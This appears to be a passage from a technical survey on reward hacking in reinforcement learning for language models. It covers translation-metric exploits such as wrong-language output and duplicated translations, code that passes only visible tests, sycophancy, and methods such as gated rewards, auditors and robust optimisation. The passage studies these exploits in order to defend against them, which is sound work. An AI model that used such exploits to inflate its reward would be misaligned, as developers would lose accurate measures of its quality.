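Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, first looked for exploits, then built a check for each. They wanted to improve translation into languages with few human translations, so they trained with GRPO on source sentences alone. Their main score was MetricX, a learned metric that can work without a reference translation. It runs from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect.

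MetricX gave high scores to several kinds of bad output. For a French sentence that the model should have translated into German, an Italian translation scored −0.35 and a French paraphrase scored −0.37. Other high-scoring outputs left out part of the source or invented details. A model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to write every translation twice. MetricX reads the source, the translation and, if there is one, the reference as a single text, so the second copy looked like a reference that the first copy matched perfectly. The 8-billion-parameter models did not learn to do this.

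Liu and colleagues added two checks and called the resulting method WALAR. A language identifier gives any output in the wrong language a reward of −25. For the rest, a word aligner pairs source and output words with similar meanings, and the reward is

$$\text{MetricX} + 20\,F, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs divided by the length of the output, and $R$ is the number of pairs divided by the length of the source. Suppose a 20-word source and a 20-word translation have 18 pairs. Then $F$ is 0.90. Adding ten invented words lowers $P$ to 0.60 and $F$ to 0.72, which costs 3.6 points of reward.

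The aligner could also be gamed. A word copied from the source aligns perfectly with itself, so the reward encouraged translations that mixed the two languages. Liu and colleagues therefore detect passages that are not in the target language and mask them before scoring the alignment.

They trained LLaMAX, an 8-billion-parameter model, with and without each check. In the table, spBLEU is BLEU computed on word pieces, and xCOMET is a learned metric that they set to its minimum for outputs in the wrong language. Both scores are averages for translation from seven languages into all the others.

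| Training reward | Wrong language | Average tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| MetricX and both checks | 4.4% | 65 | 18.11 | 70.25 |
| Human references | 0% | 62 | – | – |

All the training runs had a KL penalty, but the model trained on MetricX alone still used the wrong language. The language check fixed this, but spBLEU stayed below its starting value until the word aligner was added to the reward. The paper claims that the full reward was best on both metrics, but in its own results xCOMET was slightly higher without the aligner. A developer who checked only xCOMET would have chosen the version without the aligner, which had a much lower spBLEU.

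The weight of the aligner mattered too. These are averages on the validation set, over translation from and into the seven languages:

| Aligner weight | spBLEU | MetricX | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | −4.38 | 73.58 |
| 5 | 18.32 | −4.82 | 73.99 |
| 10 | 19.21 | −5.17 | 73.44 |
| 15 | 19.55 | −5.15 | 72.85 |
| 20 | 19.71 | −5.27 | 72.53 |
| 25 | 16.66 | −5.35 | 71.09 |

A weight of 5 produced most of the spBLEU gain. Liu and colleagues chose a weight of 20 because it had the highest spBLEU, which they trusted more than metrics related to the training score. At 25, all three metrics were worse than at 20. The policy may have started to exploit the aligner at that weight, but Liu and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

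The human evidence covers only two translation directions. Native speakers compared WALAR's translations with the starting model's, shown in random order. From Azerbaijani into Portuguese, they preferred WALAR's in 42% of cases and the starting model's in 24%, with 34% ties. From English into Kannada, they preferred WALAR's in 51% and the starting model's in 10%, with 39% ties. Gemini 3 Flash, a model judge that also saw the references, gave the starting model an average score of 57 out of 100 and WALAR 67. These comparisons support the method as a whole, but people did not rate the versions with a check missing.

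### MetricX with a little BLEU

A developer who has reference translations can add BLEU to the reward. Jinnai (2026), in *CAT-Translate*, did this for a family of small Japanese–English models. The main score was again MetricX, which in his tests gave the best possible score to an untranslated copy of the source. It also largely ignored formatting symbols and tolerated added explanations. The reward was

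$$\text{MetricX} + 0.1\,\text{BLEU} - \text{format penalty} - \text{length penalty}.$$

The format penalty compares the line breaks and formatting symbols in the source and the translation. The length penalty begins when the translation is more than 20% longer or shorter than the reference. The whole reward drops to zero if the translation is less than half or more than twice the reference's length, or if its formatting differs too much from the source's.

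Training used multi-objective GRPO, which standardises each score separately within a group of samples before adding them. This stops a score with a large numerical range from dominating the sum, but it removes information about how badly an exploit does on each one. Suppose a group contains six identical honest translations and two copies of an exploit that scores higher than them on MetricX and lower on BLEU. After standardisation, the exploit's advantage is +1.73 on MetricX and −1.73 on BLEU, however large or small the original differences were. With a weight of 0.1 on BLEU, the total is +1.56. BLEU can help choose between honest translations, but at this weight it can't block such an exploit, so the penalties have to. None of the penalties checks the output's language directly.

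Jinnai monitored the outputs by hand during training and saw no sign that the models were exploiting the reward. He did not train versions without BLEU or without the penalties, so the contribution of each is unknown. His own inspection is the only human evidence, and it can miss errors. In one of his examples, a competing model translated a sentence about treating septic shock and added a long note about its word choices. Jinnai calls the translation good apart from the note, and a model judge gave it 5 out of 5, but it replaces the drug fludrocortisone with a different one, dexamethasone.

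For most languages, developers first need a metric they can trust. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) describe Meta's translation models, which cover more than 1,600 languages and are trained partly with reinforcement learning. They warn that BLEU and chrF++ fail to capture whether the meaning is right, and that metrics that do not use reference translations need careful validation across different kinds of languages. They therefore collected human judgements of translations in 161 directions and built BLASER 3, a quality-estimation model that agreed with those judgements better than earlier metrics did. This repairs the metric for ordinary translations but does not test it on the outputs of a policy trained to maximise it.

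### When adding scores makes the outcome worse

Two accurate scores can also produce a bad result when a developer adds them. Li, Woo and colleagues, whose model gave an eight-token wrong answer after training on correctness and brevity, analysed why this happens. In their model, one strategy always earns the brevity reward and is correct with probability $\eta$. The other strategy is brief with probability $\eta$ and correct with probability $\eta + (1-\eta)\rho$, where $\rho$ measures how often honest effort succeeds. If both rewards are 0 or 1 and the developer adds them, the brief strategy leads by

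$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho).$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the brief strategy has an average reward of 1.10 and the honest strategy 1.01. The average GRPO update then provably moves all the probability to the brief strategy from any starting point, so correctness ends at 10% instead of 91%. The result holds for any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit when a response succeeds on only one of them.

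It is debatable whether this is a fault of aggregation, because an equal sum gives a brief wrong answer the same reward as a long right one, and the policy optimises that sum. A developer who disagrees with equal weighting could give correctness a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, which would make the honest strategy clearly better on average. But GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo the weighting. If none of eight responses to a hard problem is correct and one is brief, the brief response gets an advantage of 2.65 whether brevity has a weight of 0.1 or 1.

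Li, Woo and colleagues tested several ways of combining two rewards on mathematics problems. One pair was correctness and brevity. The other was correctness and a faulty check that rewarded any negative answer, although only about 5% of the right answers were negative. The table shows the share of problems the model solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Reward | 1.7B model, brevity | 1.7B model, negative | 4B model, brevity | 4B model, negative |
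|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.0% | 14.0% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 48.1% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Equal sum | 13.8% | 2.6% | 22.0% | 4.1% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2% | 4.0% | 21.3% | 61.6% |
| Each score standardised | 15.1% | 3.3% | 21.7% | 2.1% |
| Constrained | 14.0% | 3.5% | 22.2% | 4.0% |
| Gated on correctness | 45.3% | 49.4% | 58.1% | 63.2% |

The weights of 0.9 and 0.1 worked for the larger model with the negative-answer reward and failed in the other three cases. In a separate comparison on the smaller model, lowering the weight of the negative-answer reward delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Standardising each score, as in multi-objective GRPO, failed in all four cases.

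The last row is their own method, Trust-Anchored Gating. It pays the additional reward only when the answer is correct:

$$R = R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda},$$

where $R_P$ is 1 for a correct answer and $R_A$ is 1 for a brief one. With $\lambda = 1$, a correct brief answer earns 1, a correct long one earns 0.5 and a wrong one earns nothing. With the brevity reward, gating made responses 33% and 44% shorter than training on correctness alone, at a cost of 3 to 5 percentage points in problems solved. On programming tasks, it kept accuracy at about the level of correctness-only training and made the programs run somewhat faster.

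The method chooses which score to trust by training briefly on each one alone and measuring how far the policy moves. Training on correctness moved it least in every test. The method requires an extra run for each score, and a small movement doesn't guarantee that a score tracks quality. If the base model already writes an exploit fairly often, the policy doesn't have to move far to use it all the time.

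Gating also needs one score that is nearly right, such as a mathematics checker's. MetricX is not accurate enough, so a gate in translation suits narrow conditions that a program can check, such as whether the output is in the right language. WALAR uses a language check this way, so a good MetricX score cannot compensate for the wrong language.

### Stopping a score at its useful limit

The "constrained" row adapts an idea that Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023. They assume that each score tracks quality only up to some value, and they train the policy to reach that value without going past it. If the limit for score $k$ is $\theta_k$, its weight $\mu_k$ changes during training:

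$$\mu_k \leftarrow \mu_k + \eta\,\big(\theta_k - \mathbb{E}[r_k]\big),$$

where $\eta$ is now a step size. The weight rises while the average score is below the limit and falls once it is above. It can become negative, which pushes the score back down. The developer no longer has to guess fixed weights but has to find the limits, which takes measurements of real quality. The limits also depend on which scores the developer combines, because correlated scores affect one another.

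Policies that meet the same limit on the average proxy score can differ in quality. In the example with A, B and C, a policy that always writes A has an average proxy score of 0.60 and a quality of 0.90. A policy that writes B three quarters of the time and C one quarter of the time also averages 0.60, but its quality is 0.40. The method therefore relies on the starting policy, and on any KL penalty, to steer training toward the better of the two.

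The failure in all four columns of the table shows that a constraint is not enough when the additional reward is much easier to earn than the main one. This failure is weaker evidence against the original method, because Li, Woo and colleagues tested a version that turns the constraint into a single reward for GRPO, and they used tasks that reward exact correctness rather than a score that slowly stops tracking quality.

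### Retraining the score as the policy changes

To keep a learned score reliable as the policy changes, the developer can retrain it on the policy's new outputs. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this for Chinese video subtitles. They trained a reward model to score GPT-4o's translations above those of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, then trained the Qwen model on that reward.

With a fixed reward model, the policy added content that was not in the source and still scored well. The reward model had been 99.5% accurate at telling the two translators apart, but only on the Qwen model's original translations. According to GPT-4o's ratings, the policy's translations first approached GPT-4o's in quality and then got worse, while the reward kept rising.

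RIVAL alternates between training the policy and training the reward model. After each round of policy training, the reward model learns to distinguish GPT-4o's translations from the policy's latest translations and some of its earlier ones. In another version, the reward model also learns to predict BLEU, so BLEU can influence the reward without a reference for each new output. The table shows results on subtitles without BLEU prediction and on English–Chinese WMT data with and without it.

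| Training | Subtitles: GPT-4o rating | Subtitles: COMETKiwi | WMT: BLEU, preference only | WMT: BLEU, with BLEU prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 64.03 | 31.50 | 31.50 |
| Supervised | 3.46 | 65.89 | 38.77 | 38.77 |
| Round 1 | 3.26 | 65.22 | 33.34 | 34.76 |
| Round 2 | 3.68 | 66.27 | 31.74 | 38.62 |
| Round 3 | 3.53 | 66.49 | 30.14 | 39.39 |

Updating the reward model helped in round 2, but the subtitle rating fell in round 3 even as COMETKiwi rose. Li, Yu and colleagues suggest that preferences alone leave the policy too much freedom, so they added BLEU. But they report the BLEU version only on WMT data, so the table doesn't show whether it would have prevented the drop on subtitles. On WMT, the version without BLEU scored lower on BLEU in each further round while its COMETKiwi score rose from 69.6 to 71.9, which could mean either paraphrase or hacking.

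GPT-4o supplied both the subtitle translations to imitate and the ratings, so a policy could get higher ratings by picking up GPT-4o's habits. The method also takes a lot of computation. The reward model has 72 billion parameters, ten times as many as the translator, and every round requires new translations and more training of both models. Performance on other languages fell. BLEU on English–German dropped from 27.2 to 25.3 over three rounds with BLEU prediction, though supervised training lowered it further, to 22.2.

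*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searches for exploits before the main training run. It keeps the reward model fixed and trains a language model, the Hacker, to score highly on it. A small classifier, the Auditor, uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability $A$ that a response is genuine. The Hacker also earns reward for a high $A$, so each model's progress makes the other's task harder.

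The Auditor needs examples of exploits, but a high score alone doesn't make a response an exploit. Beigi and colleagues select Hacker responses that score higher than the response people preferred and whose activations differ from the rejected response's in another direction than the preferred response's do. During the main run, the policy receives the gated reward

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma},$$

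where $\gamma$ sets how severe the gate is. If an exploit scores 0.9 and an honest response 0.6, and the Auditor gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9, then at $\gamma = 1$ their rewards are 0.18 and 0.54. The formula needs positive scores. A suspected exploit with a score of −2 and a probability of 0.1 would receive −0.2, so the gate would improve its reward. A developer whose reward model produces negative scores should shift them first.

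The next table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy is the rate at which the model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing visible tests without solving the problem. "Retrained reward" means the reward model learned from the Hacker's responses, with no Auditor.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
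| None | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Retrained reward | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor kept nearly all of PPO's gain in helpfulness and removed most of its sycophancy. It did better than retraining the reward model on the same Hacker's responses, so the extra training data doesn't explain the whole improvement. Code gaming still rose from 3.8% to 18.4%. A Hacker trained only on code gaming became more sycophantic, which shows that exploits carried over between tasks.

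The method adds a full reinforcement-learning run for the Hacker, and it needs preference data and access to the reward model's activations. It therefore doesn't apply to BLEU or to a judge that developers can use only through an API. The Auditor stays fixed during the main run and becomes part of the proxy. Beigi and colleagues expect it to remain effective because the Hacker was already trained to evade it, but a longer run or a different policy could find exploits that the Hacker missed.

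### Preparing for every reward that fits the proxy

All these repairs depend on a person or model finding the exploits. Robust optimisation instead assumes only that the true reward has a correlation of $\rho$ with the proxy on the base policy's outputs, and looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward with that correlation.

The worst case has a simple formula. Rescale the proxy and the true reward to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the base policy's outputs. Let $\tilde J$ be the policy's average proxy on this scale, and let

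$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

measure its distance from the base policy. The lowest possible average of the true reward is then

$$\rho\,\tilde J - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \tilde J^2}.$$

The correlation guarantees the first term. The second is a penalty for changes in probability that are not proportional to the proxy, and it is zero for policies of the form

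$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,\big(1 + t\,\tilde r(y)\big).$$

Such a policy gains $\rho t$ standard deviations of true quality, regardless of the true reward's other properties. It multiplies probabilities by a linear function of the proxy, so it favours extreme scores much less than the KL optimum, which multiplies them by an exponential of the proxy.

In the example with A, B and C, the base policy writes them with probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and the proxy's correlation with quality is 0.60. The robust optimum removes B and writes A 94% of the time and C 6%. Its quality is 0.85, while no KL penalty could raise quality above about 0.753. The optimum is the same for any assumed correlation between 0 and 0.86. Above that, it jumps to always writing C, so the developer must not greatly overestimate the correlation.

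Laidlaw and colleagues also start their definition of reward hacking from a correlated proxy, and they use a similar bound to argue for penalising $\chi^2$ instead of KL. The two penalties differ most on outputs that the base policy rarely writes. If the base policy writes an output once in a million samples and the trained policy writes it 10% of the time, the KL from the base policy is about 1.1 nats, but the $\chi^2$ is about 10,000.

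This caution also limits the gains. The range of penalty-free policies ends when some output's probability reaches zero. If the worst outputs score four standard deviations below average, $t$ can reach only 0.25, and with a correlation of 0.6 the guaranteed gain is 0.15 standard deviations of quality. An excellent output that the base policy rarely writes is held back as much as an exploit with the same score. $\chi^2$ is also hard to estimate from samples because rare outputs dominate it. Nobody has to find the exploits in advance, but the developer still needs human ratings of the base policy's outputs to estimate the correlation.
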